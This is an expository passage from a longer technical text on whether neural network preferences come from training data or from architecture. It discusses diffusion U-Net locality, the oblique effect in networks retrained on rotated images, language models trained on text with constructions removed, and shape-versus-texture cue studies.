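As expected, a W appeared in the U-Nets' sensitivity fields once the noise was weak enough. This is direct evidence that changing the data can make a convolutional network use distant pixels. It doesn't show what would happen without the correlations between neighbouring pixels, because the altered photographs still had them.

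A stricter test would shuffle the pixels of every image in the same random way. This would move the strong correlations to pixels that are far apart, and the linear denoiser's weights would move with them. If a U-Net trained on these images still favoured nearby pixels, its architecture would be contributing to that preference.

### How much the correlations explain

Lukoianov and colleagues also tested how well several calculations predict the pictures a trained U-Net generates. Their own method compares patches, as Kamb and Ganguli's does, but takes the shape of each patch from the linear denoiser. The table shows the average r² for three datasets, including MNIST, which contains handwritten digits.

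| Prediction | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's method | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Linear denoiser | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' method | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| The same U-Net trained from another seed | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The last row shows how much of the output a second training run reproduces when only the seed changes. The data-based patches come fairly close to that level on faces, but on MNIST they explain only about half of what the second run reproduces. The rest could come from the architecture, the optimiser, or regularities in the data that correlations between pairs of pixels don't capture.

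Their method also involves some tuning. It keeps a pixel in the patch only if the pixel's weight in the linear denoiser exceeds a set percentage of the largest weight. Raising this threshold from 0.5% to 5% increased r² from 0.40 to 0.77 on CIFAR-10 but reduced it from 0.49 to 0.21 on MNIST. If an experimenter chooses the threshold that best fits the trained network, the prediction no longer comes from the data alone. The plain linear denoiser has no such threshold and still beat Kamb and Ganguli's method on four of the five datasets in the study.

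Kamb and Ganguli's method scored above 0.9 in their own tests but only 0.30 in Lukoianov and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10. The two groups trained different networks, and the length of training may also matter. Hunt and colleagues found that a local theory of the same kind predicted U-Nets and transformers best after about 10 to 30 passes through the data, with a median r² of roughly 0.85 to 0.93, and that the agreement then slowly declined. Lukoianov and colleagues trained for 200 passes.

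### What the architecture contributes

Diffusion models with different designs often generate almost the same picture from the same noise if they were trained on the same data. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) notes that this happens even when the models were trained on separate parts of one dataset. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (Niedoba and colleagues, 2025) suggests that networks learn local denoising because it comes close to meeting the training objective on much of the data. This explanation would apply to any design capable of local denoising.

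However, designs that look different may share the feature that matters. *What Architectural Inductive Bias Makes Diffusion Models Succeed?* (2026), an ICML paper, identifies one such feature as sparse connectivity, which means that each unit receives input from only a few coordinates. Both convolutional and transformer denoisers have it, and the paper proves that it makes memorising the training data strictly harder than in a fully connected network.

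The design has this effect because gradient descent tends to avoid some of the solutions that fit the training data, and which ones it avoids depends on the geometry of each unit's inputs. With sparse connections, those inputs are small, low-dimensional patches instead of whole images. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) derives a similar dependence on patch geometry for two-layer ReLU networks.

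Comparing a U-Net with a transformer tests whether convolution is necessary, but it can't rule out a contribution from sparse connections, because both networks have them. The linear denoiser doesn't, since it connects every input pixel to every output pixel. It is still local, so locality doesn't require sparse connections, though they may help to prevent copying.

Small architectural changes can also have large effects. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained several versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 face photographs and started generation from the same noise.

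| U-Net | Generated images |
|---|---|
| Standard, with three pooling layers | New, fairly realistic faces |
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training images |
| Two pooling layers | Highly distorted |
| Fewer channels (filters per layer) | Blurred |
| Circular padding, which joins opposite edges of the image | Features without regard to their usual location |

Extra pooling layers let each output pixel use a larger area of the input. With four layers, the network came close to the optimum that copies, but with two, it apparently couldn't use a large enough area to form a face. The versions with fewer channels and with circular padding could use the same area as the standard network, so its size can't explain their different results.

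Levine and Weiss conclude that a network's ability to generate new, realistic images depends on how data and architecture interact. This is compatible with much of what Lukoianov and colleagues found, because the two groups studied different outcomes. A network can learn from the data which pixels are useful while its architecture affects whether it copies training images. Lukoianov and colleagues also accept that architecture affects image quality. However, a training set of 1,000 faces is small, and the version with four pooling layers might copy less with more data.

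Hunt and colleagues explain how copying depends on the amount of training data. In their theory, each pixel's estimate uses only part of the noisy image, such as a patch around the pixel. If that part contains enough information to identify one training image, the model memorises. If it doesn't, the estimate blends several images and the model can generate something new. The boundary is where

I = ln N

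where I is the information that the visible part carries about the original image and N is the number of training images. With 50,000 images, ln N is about 10.8, or 15.6 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single out one image.

A patch carries more information when there is less noise, so it has to shrink as the noise falls to keep the model from memorising. Hunt and colleagues found that the local models they studied, and networks early in training, stay close to the boundary of memorisation throughout generation. This gives another reason for the patches to shrink, and it doesn't depend on convolution.

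Their theory still assumes that something restricts the information each pixel uses. The architecture can do this, but the early agreement with transformers suggests that limited training can have a similar effect. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) also lists limited network capacity and the size of the training steps among the known reasons diffusion models don't reach the optimum, which copies the training data. These influences are difficult to separate, and *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) studies only U-Nets because its authors consider controlled comparisons between architectures delicate.

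### Sufficient causes and actual causes

If the calculation matches the trained network, the regularity in the data is enough to produce the preference in the learner used for the calculation. Something else may still have produced the preference in the network.

Suppose a network's design prevents each output pixel from using pixels more than three away, and the training images have no correlations beyond that distance. The linear denoiser and the network would then use the same area. If the images had long-range correlations, the linear denoiser would start to use distant pixels, but the network would stay local because its design alone is enough to make it local.

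Finding the actual cause requires data for which the two explanations predict different results. The faces are one such case, and the added letter is stronger evidence because the experimenters themselves changed the correlations. In those U-Nets, the data caused the W in the sensitivity fields. The evidence is less direct for the ordinary round patches on CIFAR-10, since nobody in these studies removed the correlations between neighbours and retrained the U-Net.

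The result also depends on which learner is used for the calculation. The exact optimum also comes from the data and the objective, without any assumption about architecture, but Lukoianov and colleagues found that its sensitivity fields resemble those of trained networks only when there is a lot of noise. The linear denoiser stays local at low noise partly because it is too limited to memorise the images. The same data therefore produce locality only in some learners. Limitations other than convolution can lead to locality, but a learner with no limitations would copy the training images.

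A mismatch between the calculation and the network is also hard to interpret, because the linear denoiser uses only the average image and the covariances. Levine and Weiss prove that linear denoisers trained on two datasets with the same averages and covariances generate the same distribution of images, even if the datasets differ in other ways. A trained network that departs from the linear prediction may have learned a more complex regularity from the data, so the departure doesn't have to come from its architecture.

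*Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) goes beyond covariances and uses a measure of information to work out when local denoising is possible. It finds that local denoising can work early and late in generation but must fail during a short transition in between, and it locates this transition in experiments on MNIST. If a network used only nearby pixels even during the transition, the data could not explain this, and the architecture or the training method would be a more likely source.

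## Retraining on altered data

A calculation from the data alone can't show that a regularity caused a network's preference. To test that, an experimenter can change the regularity, train the same architecture again from random weights, and check whether the preference changes.

The clearest example concerns the oblique effect. People notice a small tilt more easily in a horizontal or vertical line than in a diagonal one. Cats, octopuses and goldfish also show this effect, and so do image networks trained on photographs. We can ask whether it comes from the data or the architecture, even though it isn't a choice between two answers like texture and shape.

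An image network's preference for horizontal and vertical edges could come from its data or its architecture. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* (2025) reports that photographs of both natural and human-made scenes contain more horizontal and vertical edges than diagonal ones. But image networks also receive their pixels on a square grid and process them with square filters. In an ordinary network, the common edges line up with the grid, so both explanations predict the same result. Retraining the network on photographs rotated so that these edges no longer line up with the grid separates the two explanations.

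### Training on rotated photographs

In *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience*, Henderson and Serences (2021) made three versions of ImageNet, rotating every photograph by 0 degrees in the first, 22.5 in the second and 45 in the third. They trained four copies of the convolutional network VGG-16 on each version.

They also faded each picture to grey outside a circle, because the horizontal and vertical borders of a square picture would not have rotated with the photograph. They left out random left-right flips, a common augmentation, because a flip reverses the direction of a tilt. In the pictures rotated by 22.5 degrees, flips would have added a second set of common edge orientations, tilted 22.5 degrees the other way. They then measured the edges in all 1.3 million pictures and confirmed that the most common orientations had shifted as intended.

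To measure how well a layer distinguishes an orientation θ from slightly different ones, they used Fisher information. For one unit, it is

FI(θ) = (slope of the average response at θ)² / (variance of the response at θ)

Suppose a unit's average response is 10 at 43 degrees and 12 at 47 degrees, a slope of 0.5 per degree. If the variance is 4, the Fisher information at 45 degrees is 0.5²/4 = 0.0625. A steeper slope makes nearby orientations easier to tell apart, and a more variable response makes them harder to tell apart. A layer's score is the sum of its units' Fisher information. The variance came from differences among the test pictures, which were photographs filtered to keep only a narrow range of orientations, with 48 pictures for each of 180 orientations.

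The size of the bias is

B = (P − Q)/(P + Q)

where P is the information near the orientations of interest and Q is the information near baseline orientations, halfway between the diagonals and horizontal or vertical. A score of 0 means no bias, and a layer with twice as much information at the peaks as at the baseline scores 1/3.

All twelve networks discriminated best near the orientations that were most common in their own training pictures. The bias was about as large after training on rotated pictures as after training on upright ones. The most sharply tuned units also tended to prefer the most common orientations.

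Henderson and Serences tested four copies of VGG-16 with random weights as an untrained control. Their later layers had a weak bias towards horizontal and vertical, which at the deepest layer was less than a fifth of the bias in a publicly available pretrained VGG-16. The architecture may therefore slightly favour the axes of the pixel grid, but training on rotated pictures was enough to move the best discrimination to other orientations.

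The data do not explain every detail of the result. If the networks encoded orientation as efficiently as possible, Fisher information would be proportional to the square of each orientation's frequency and would peak exactly at the most common orientations. Instead, it peaked a few degrees to either side and dipped in between. This happens because many units are tuned to the most common orientations, and a unit's response hardly changes at the top of its tuning curve. The measured bias also depends on the test pictures. The first few layers showed little bias when tested with the filtered photographs, but many units in the first layer preferred horizontal or vertical when tested with fine gratings.

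### The part that does not rotate

*Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* (Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports the same bias in pretrained versions of VGG-16, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. The bias was absent when these architectures had random weights, and shuffling the trained weights within each layer removed it. It therefore depends on how training arranges the weights.

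Convolutional networks retrained on photographs rotated by 45 degrees became less sensitive to horizontal and vertical orientations and more sensitive to diagonal ones, but some advantage for horizontal and vertical remained. The transformer was not retrained, because of the cost, so the evidence that its bias comes from the data is less direct.

Benjamin and colleagues traced the remaining advantage to overlapping pooling on a rectangular grid. Suppose a pooling layer averages over 3×3 windows and moves the window two pixels at a time. Along a row, the windows cover pixels 1–3, 3–5, 5–7 and so on. Every odd pixel after the first belongs to two windows, and every even pixel to one. In two dimensions, a pixel can therefore count once, twice or four times.

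Each pixel in a vertical line is counted three times on average if the line is in an odd column, and 1.5 times if it is in an even one. For a diagonal line, the average is 2.5 or 2, depending on its position. A long line that tilts slightly crosses all kinds of pixel, so its average approaches 2.25. The tilt therefore changes the average by 0.75 for a vertical line but only 0.25 for a diagonal one. Real networks often take the maximum in each window instead of the average, but this simple case shows how a grid can make tilts easier to detect near its own axes.

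The pooling windows in VGG-16 do not overlap, which may help explain why the twelve networks showed little sign of a fixed advantage. The untrained control would not have revealed pooling's contribution to the bias in the architectures that Benjamin and colleagues tested, because the bias, like attention sinks, appeared only after the networks had learned something.

The group repeated the experiment with hue to avoid the problem of the grid. Hues form a circle, and no position on it corresponds to a row or column of pixels. A ResNet-18 trained on ordinary photographs was most sensitive to changes among the hues that are common in ImageNet. When the group shifted the hue of every pixel by 90 degrees and trained the network again, its sensitivity shifted accordingly.

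Hue has a fixed reference because images reach the network as separate red, green and blue channels. These colours are 120 degrees apart, so a 120-degree shift would mostly have swapped the channels, and any built-in preference for them would have looked the same. A 90-degree hue shift avoids this problem. Rotating photographs by 90 degrees would have a similar problem, because it swaps horizontal and vertical edges and so leaves the common edges on the axes of the grid.

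### Why common features come first

Vision scientists often explain the oblique effect by efficient coding, the idea that a system with limited resources should devote more of them to common stimuli. That explanation applies less obviously to large image networks, which have enough capacity to memorise millions of pictures of random noise. Benjamin and colleagues propose that gradient descent learns common features sooner, and that training stops before the network has learned the rare ones equally well.

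They show this mathematically for linear networks that learn to reproduce patches of photographs. The perfect solution is to copy every pixel, which would make the network equally sensitive to everything. To see what happens before it reaches that solution, divide the patches into principal components, which are patterns of pixels that vary independently of each other. Let λ be the variance of one component and w the fraction of it that the network reproduces. The average loss for this component is

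L = ½λ(1 − w)²

In a network with one layer, gradient descent therefore increases w at a rate of λ(1 − w). Starting from zero, the fraction after time t is

w = 1 − e^(−λt)

If two components have variances 4 and 1, the network reproduces 86% of the first and 39% of the second at t = 0.5. At t = 2, it reproduces almost all of the first and 86% of the second. Both fractions would approach 100% with unlimited training, but real training always stops. With more layers, learning follows an S-shaped curve, and the network still learns the components with more variance first.

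Common features tend to have more variance. If two features are equally strong when present, but one appears in 40% of pictures and the other in 10%, the first contributes four times as much to the average squared signal, so it has more influence on each training step.

In classification, how quickly a network learns a feature also depends on how useful the feature is for predicting the label. Benjamin and colleagues separated the effect of frequency from that of usefulness by training a small nonlinear network to recognise the orientation of gratings. They made some orientations more common than others, then added errors to the labels of the common ones until the training set contained the same total information about every orientation. The network still became more sensitive to the common orientations. However, it didn't learn features that carried no information about the labels, even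 when they were common.

The timing in VGG-16 partly fits this account. Henderson and Serences found a strong bias after 50,000 training steps. Their bias score was generally highest at around 100,000 steps and was lower at 400,000. But linear networks are much simpler than VGG-16, and the theory does not predict exactly which features a nonlinear network will learn first.

If the account is right, the data determine which orientations the network favours, while the optimiser and training length affect how strongly it favours them. Training the same network with Muon would help test this, because a simplified version of Muon does not learn the strong components of a task first.

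### Splitting the effect into two parts

When a preference follows the data only partly, an experimenter may be able to calculate how much is fixed. Let A be the advantage of horizontal and vertical over diagonal orientations, F the part that stays the same when the photographs rotate, and D the part that comes from the photographs. Rotating them by 45 degrees turns horizontal and vertical edges into diagonal ones, so it should reverse the sign of D:

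A(upright) = F + D

A(rotated) = F − D

Adding the two equations gives F, and subtracting them gives D:

F = [A(upright) + A(rotated)]/2

D = [A(upright) − A(rotated)]/2

Suppose the advantage is +0.30 after upright training and −0.20 after training on rotated photographs. Then F is (0.30 − 0.20)/2 = 0.05, and D is (0.30 + 0.20)/2 = 0.25. So 0.25/0.30, or five sixths, of the advantage after upright training comes from the photographs.

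Splitting the preference into a data effect and an architecture effect works only if the two effects add together. Training on photographs rotated by 22.5 degrees tests this. The most common edges are then equally far from the grid's axes and its diagonals, so the data should favour neither, leaving only the architecture's advantage of about 0.05. If the advantage were 0.15 instead, the data's effect would depend on how the edges line up with the grid, and the split would be misleading.

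The choice of scale can also create an apparent interaction. Suppose the grid multiplies sensitivity at horizontal and vertical by 1.2, and the data multiply sensitivity at the common orientations by 3. The ratio of sensitivity at horizontal and vertical to sensitivity at the diagonals is then 1.2 × 3 = 3.6 after upright training and 1.2/3 = 0.4 after rotated training. Because the two effects multiply, they add only on a logarithmic scale. The average of the two ratios' logarithms is the logarithm of the grid's factor, since √(3.6 × 0.4) = 1.2.

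Measuring a small fixed part also takes several training runs. If each of the two averages has an independent standard error of 0.03, the standard error of F is about 0.02. With an estimate of 0.05, the true value of F is then probably above zero, but its size is very uncertain.

F includes everything that failed to rotate, such as the borders of the pictures, and would include any bias in the test pictures, so it isn't necessarily the architecture's share. This is why the circular masks were important. To attribute F to overlapping pooling, an experimenter has to change the pooling as well.

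### Changing the right regularity

A preference can come from the data even if the data lacks the most obvious regularity. Rideaux and Welchman (2020), in *But Still It Moves*, trained a small convolutional network called MotionNet to recognise the speed and direction of moving images. The training set had 64,000 clips of sliding photographs, split equally among eight directions. More of the network's filters still came to prefer horizontal or vertical movement than diagonal movement.

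Rideaux and Welchman suspected that the network's preference came from the edges in the photographs. An edge that slides along its own length looks the same from one moment to the next, so edges mainly provide information about movement across them. A surplus of vertical edges therefore gives the network stronger evidence about horizontal movement, and a surplus of horizontal edges does the same for vertical movement. Someone who checked only the directions of movement in the training set might have concluded that the architecture was responsible.

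They trained ten networks on each of several datasets to test this:

| Training clips | Preferred directions |
|---|---|
| Upright photographs | Horizontal and vertical |
| Photographs rotated by 45 degrees | Diagonal |
| Round dots | None |
| Dots stretched horizontally or vertically | Horizontal and vertical |
| Dots stretched diagonally | Diagonal |

The round dots have no dominant orientation, and the networks trained on them had no preferred direction, so the square grid and square filters were not enough to produce the bias in this small network. The stretched dots have uneven orientations, as photographs do, but differ from photographs in almost every other way. Training on them was enough to restore the preference.

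The grid could still have affected the experiment through how the clips were made. At some speeds, a picture moving horizontally lands on whole pixels while one moving diagonally does not, and the resulting difference in blur could reveal the direction. Rideaux and Welchman chose speeds at which the picture moved by fractions of a pixel in every direction.

### Striped and dark rearing

Biologists ran similar experiments on animals decades before anyone retrained an image network. In the classic studies, kittens grew up seeing only horizontal or only vertical lines. They later behaved as if blind to the orientation they had not seen, and their visual neurons mostly preferred the one they had seen, as *Edge structure influences infants’ and toddlers’ engagement with natural scenes* (2026) recounts. Later brain imaging showed that the experienced orientation could take up to twice as much area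 in the visual cortex as the orientation at right angles to it, according to a review by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics*.

These results show that experience has a strong influence, but other rearing experiments suggest that the bias towards horizontal and vertical is partly inborn. When animals saw only diagonal lines, some tuning to horizontal and vertical survived. Animals raised in darkness had an even stronger bias than animals with normal vision, and in young ferrets the bias decreased after their eyes opened. Zhao and colleagues conclude that experience refines an intrinsic bias rather than creating it. In primates, however, Henderson and Serences cite evidence that the bias grows with age.

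Dark rearing resembles an untrained control, but it doesn't remove all activity that could shape the brain. Before an animal can see, waves of spontaneous activity spread across its retina and help to organise the visual system. An inborn bias may also reflect the environment indirectly, because evolution could have favoured brains suited to the many horizontal and vertical edges in the surroundings of the animal's ancestors.

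The rearing experiments therefore limit what the networks can show about animals. The results from VGG-16 show that uneven training pictures are enough to produce an oblique effect without an inborn bias of the same kind, but not that the effect in ferrets or people arose that way.

The kittens reared among stripes kept their biases even after years of normal vision. A network can likewise keep a preference from earlier training, which is another reason to retrain from random weights.

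### Removing sentences from text

Changing one regularity in text is harder than rotating a photograph. The simplest method is to delete every example of a construction and train a new language model on the remaining text. If the model still prefers the correct form, the preference may still come from the data rather than the architecture, because the remaining text can contain indirect evidence for that form.

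Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are unusual because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They trained small transformers on a collection of about 100 million words. Their search found the construction in 2,448 sentences of the collection, about 0.02% of all its sentences.

Each test compared the correct version of a phrase with four faulty ones. One swapped the adjective and the number, and the other three each left out a word. The model got credit only if it rated the correct version above all four, and the scoring corrected for how common the individual words were. If each comparison were a coin toss, the model would succeed (1/2)⁴ = 6.25% of the time.

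Models trained on the full text scored about 70%, while those trained on text without the construction scored 47%, still far above chance. The removed sentences therefore mattered, but the models could learn a lot about the construction without them.

To find out how, Misra and Mahowald also removed related constructions, such as plural measures used as singulars ("a few days is all we need"). This made unseen examples of the target construction 36.5% less likely on average. The drop was not just due to having less text, because they repeated other sentences to keep the total the same, and removing a similar amount of unrelated text had a much smaller effect. The related constructions mattered mainly when the model had never seen the target construction itself.

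Indirect evidence can affect a language model's predictions because the model uses the same weights for many sentences. If training on "a few days is" teaches the model that "a" can come before a plural amount, that can also change its predictions for "a beautiful five days". Deleting "a beautiful five days" from the training text doesn't undo what the model learns from "a few days is".

The group also replaced the construction with an ungrammatical reordering, such as "ninety whopping a pages". The resulting models scored about 37% on the ungrammatical form they had seen, compared with about 43% on the correct form they had not. Given the experiment with related constructions, indirect evidence explains at least part of this gap better than a built-in preference for English word order does. Ruling out indirect evidence completely might require removing so much text that what remained would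 no longer be English.

### Direct and indirect evidence in word order

*Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) goes further by reversing the direct evidence and then changing the indirect evidence too. It investigates why language models, like English speakers, tend to put the shorter phrase first. English speakers can say "gave the boy a book" or "gave a book to the boy", but most would choose "gave it to the boy who signed up for class" over "gave the boy who signed up for class it".

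The pattern could come directly from datives, which are sentences with verbs like "give", or indirectly from the rest of English, where short phrases often precede long ones. The group trained the same small transformer on different versions of about 88 million words of text, with three seeds for each version.

| Training text | Preference for putting the shorter phrase first |
|---|---|
| Original | Clear |
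| Every dative appears in both orders | Weaker |
| Every dative appears in the opposite order | Roughly cancelled |
| No datives | Still present |
| No datives, and all other sentences reordered to put short phrases first | Present |
| No datives, and all other sentences reordered to put long phrases first | Mostly lost |

The first three rows give a rough estimate of the additive split. Reversing the datives changes the sign of the direct evidence's effect but does not change the effect of the indirect evidence. If the two effects are additive and the preference disappears, they must be about equal in size. Balancing the datives should then leave about half of the original preference, which fits the weaker preference that Yao and colleagues found.

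Here, the part of the preference that stayed the same when the datives changed also comes largely from data. It persisted because the rest of the text was unchanged, and it changed once the researchers reordered the other sentences. If they had stopped after removing the datives, they might have attributed the surviving preference to the transformer's architecture.

Reordering the text is a less precise intervention than the others, because the result no longer reads like English and depends on a program that identifies the grammatical parts of each sentence. Still, the preference weakened gradually as long phrases came first more often in the text, which would be hard to explain if the architecture alone produced the preference.

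Both groups also had to deal with examples that their searches missed. Yao and colleagues checked 4,000 sentences that their program had classified as containing no dative and found one mistake. With about nine million such sentences, this suggests that

9,000,000 × 1/4,000 = 2,250

datives remained. The group added 2,250 datives in the opposite order to offset them in the versions where the datives were balanced or removed. One mistake is very little evidence for an exact rate, so the true number could be several times higher, but even then it would be small compared with the 66,822 datives in the original training set.

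Misra and Mahowald instead assumed that their search had missed 300 examples, and tested whether so few could matter. In the original text, they replaced 300 of the phrases they had found with an ungrammatical version, then trained new models on the result. Their conclusions did not change.

### Steering a large model with selected data

Training a large language model from scratch many times is usually too expensive. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (September 2026), Wen, Wu and colleagues tried a cheaper method on OLMo3-32B, a 32-billion-weight model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions, called checkpoints. They reported that they could steer one of the model's preferences by choosing which pretraining data it received next.

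The preference is for one of two rules that both fit the examples in a prompt. One prompt gives arithmetic problems whose answers happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, then asks for 68 − 60. A model can either continue the sequence and give the next number, or do the arithmetic and answer 8.

OLMo3-32B switched repeatedly between these rules during its original pretraining. It did the arithmetic correctly in 81% of cases after 2.17 trillion tokens of text, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its performance on ordinary benchmarks remained stable throughout. A single training step hardly changed the preference, and averaging the weights of several checkpoints reduced the swings but did not eliminate them.

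Wen and colleagues suspected that the data in each stretch of training helped determine which rule the model followed. They took an intermediate checkpoint and continued pretraining it on three selections of the original data. With randomly chosen data, the model kept switching between the two rules. When they used data that had moved the model toward one rule in the original run, it settled on that rule, whether that was continuing the sequence or doing the arithmetic.

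All three runs started from the same checkpoint, so the difference between them shows that the choice of data can control this preference. It doesn't show which property of the data is responsible, because the group selected the data by their effect and not by a known regularity. The next step would be to find a regularity that differs between the selections and change only that. The experiment was also small and preliminary, and it used a single test.

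Model size also mattered. The 7-billion-weight version of OLMo3 followed superficial patterns more often, and on some tests it did so throughout pretraining. Wen and colleagues suggest that the two ways of answering compete for limited capacity and that the data influence which one the model uses. If so, the same selection of data could affect a smaller model differently.

Swings like these could also distort the results of other retraining experiments that compare a single checkpoint from a model trained on ordinary data with one from a model trained on altered data. One might score 81% and the other 0% simply because they were at different points in a swing. Comparing many checkpoints from several seeds would guard against this.

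## Training on data that favour neither answer

An experimenter can train a network on examples that two rules fit equally well, instead of changing one regularity in the data. Because the data favour neither rule, the network's choice between them shows the learner's own bias. Gordon and Desjardins's blue cube and red sphere form a very small training set of this kind.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built larger sets on the same principle. Suppose pictures come in three colours and three shapes, which makes nine combinations. The training set contains only three, such as red squares labelled 1, green ellipses labelled 2 and blue triangles labelled 3. The test contains all nine, and the experimenter scores the answers once by colour and once by shape.

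A network that follows only colour scores 9/9 by colour and 3/9 by shape, because the two rules agree only on the three training combinations. A network scores 6/9 by both rules if it follows colour on three of the other six combinations and shape on the remaining three.

Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a ResNet and a vision transformer on simple objects against a black background. Colour, size, shape and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. Over ten sets of initial weights, all three architectures scored close to 100% when graded on colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored about 33% when graded on any other cue, so they did not use those cues, while the ResNet used them a little. When colour no longer predicted the label, size became the preferred cue.

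To explain the order of preference, the group looked for the smallest ResNet that could memorise the labels for each cue. It needed about 1,200 weights for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape, and even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This fits the idea of Valle Pérez and colleagues that more of the possible weight settings produce simple functions. However, this test measures what is simple for a ResNet, which may differ from what is simple for another learner.

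The initial weights could also determine which cue a network preferred. The group first taught ResNets to classify by one cue, using labels that only that cue predicted. They then randomly changed the weights and trained the networks on the ambiguous set. The networks kept the cue they had learned after small changes, but after larger ones, those that had learned shape, size or orientation gradually switched to colour.

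A training set can be balanced between the rules an experimenter has in mind and still favour a different one. In one experiment with photographs of faces, ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well, and the networks relied on ethnicity most. But the three cues together did not account for the networks' perfect accuracy on pictures like the training ones, so the faces probably contained another cue that nobody had labelled.

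### Learning each rule separately

In a related design, the experimenter trains one network on labels that follow the first rule and another on labels that follow the second, then compares how quickly and well they learn. This shows whether an architecture can learn each rule, but not which one it would learn if both fit the training data.

Hermann and colleagues used this design to look for the source of the texture preference. Their best-controlled pictures were Navon figures, in which many copies of a small letter form a large one. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture, so both tasks have 26 possible answers and use the same outlines at different scales. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with less data and less training. They concluded that the texture preference seems to come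 from training on ImageNet, not from the networks' inductive biases.

The Navon result shows that these architectures can learn shape easily, but not that they would rely on shape when texture also worked. Jarvers and Neumann (2024), in *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, ran both designs on the same kind of picture and got different results.

In one of their training sets, the first class contained horizontal rectangles in red or blue, and the second contained vertical rectangles in green or magenta. After training, they tested the networks on grey rectangles, which can be told apart only by shape. They also trained new networks on grey rectangles from the start. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

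| Network | Accuracy on grey rectangles after training on coloured ones | Accuracy after training on grey ones |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 50% | 98.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 50% | 75.5% |
| ViT-B-16 and Swin-T, two transformers | 50% | 50% |
| Small convolutional network | about 50% | nearly 100% |
| The same with spatial competition | 86.5% | nearly 100% |

VGG-19 could learn shape almost perfectly, but it ignored shape when colour was available. A network's success at learning each feature separately is therefore poor evidence that it has no preference between them.

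The two transformers failed even when shape was the only cue, but both learned the task after pretraining on ImageNet. Their architecture can therefore support the rule, and the failure has more to do with training from random weights on these simple pictures.

Jarvers and Neumann trace the preference for colour to the way gradient descent averages over examples. A filter that responds weakly to red receives much the same correction from every red rectangle, so the corrections add up. The correction to a filter for vertical edges depends on the colour of the rectangle and the brightness of the background, so corrections from different pictures partly cancel. For example, if ten pictures each raise a weight by one unit, the average change is 1, but if six raise it by one unit and four lower it by one unit, the average change is 0.2.

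The last row of the table supports this account. In that network, spatial competition makes neighbouring positions suppress each other, so fewer units are active and different pictures change different weights. The network followed shape in 68.6% of cases where shape and colour disagreed. But the experiment changed the architecture and kept gradient descent, so it shows that the architecture and the optimiser work together, not that the optimiser alone is responsible.

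### Which part of ImageNet training matters

Hermann and colleagues then looked for the part of ImageNet training that affects the texture preference. They first suspected random cropping, a standard augmentation that enlarges a random piece of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area. A small crop may cut off most of an object's outline but still show much of its surface. On the cue-conflict pictures, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 28.4% when trained with centre crops and 19.5% when trained with random crops. Three other architectures also had a lower shape bias with random crops.

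They then made the random crops larger and added colour changes, blur and noise. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above. The last column gives accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings of the ImageNet categories.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 22.4% |
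| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 30.9% |
| More frequent augmentation | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 30.4% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 30.5% |

Much of this gain came from more shape answers. If shape answers had stayed at 11.7% while texture answers fell to 23.3%, shape bias would have reached only 33%. After the first three augmentations, shape bias rose from 36.1% to 62.2%, but accuracy on sketches hardly improved. The later changes may have made the networks choose shape more often when it conflicted with texture, without making them much better at recognising objects from outlines. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.9% to 71.1% over the same steps, which could hide some improvement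 in recognising outlines.

Architecture and objective had smaller effects. With ordinary supervised training, AlexNet had a shape bias of 29.8% and ResNet-50 had 21.9%. Replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with local attention changed its shape bias only from 23.2% to 20.2%. A ResNet-50 trained to recognise how far a picture had been rotated scored 32.3%, and one trained with SimCLR, an objective that matches two altered copies of the same picture, scored 37.0%. SimCLR's built-in augmentation probably explains that gain, because a network trained with the same augmentation and the ordinary objective scored 40.4%. Hermann and colleagues also found more shape bias at higher learning rates.

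These results conflict with Kayyam's 2026 claim that the texture preference has an architectural root, but less than they first appear to. Kayyam trained networks on an equal-evidence set of striped squares and dotted circles, and the networks followed texture. The Navon experiment does not contradict that finding, because its networks could not choose between rules. Together, the two experiments suggest that convolutional networks can learn shape easily but may still favour texture when either cue would work.

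Kayyam also argues that augmentation can't remove the preference. The rise to 62.2% in an unchanged architecture is strong evidence against this if "preference" means what a network does when cues conflict. If it means a failure to use an object's overall form, the flat results on sketches don't contradict Kayyam's view. Convolution isn't the root cause under either meaning, since replacing it with attention barely changed the score. The preference more likely comes from something many designs share, such as gradient descent, and from differences in how easily a network can pick up each cue. ImageNet training can then strengthen or reverse it.

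### Directions that a design learns easily

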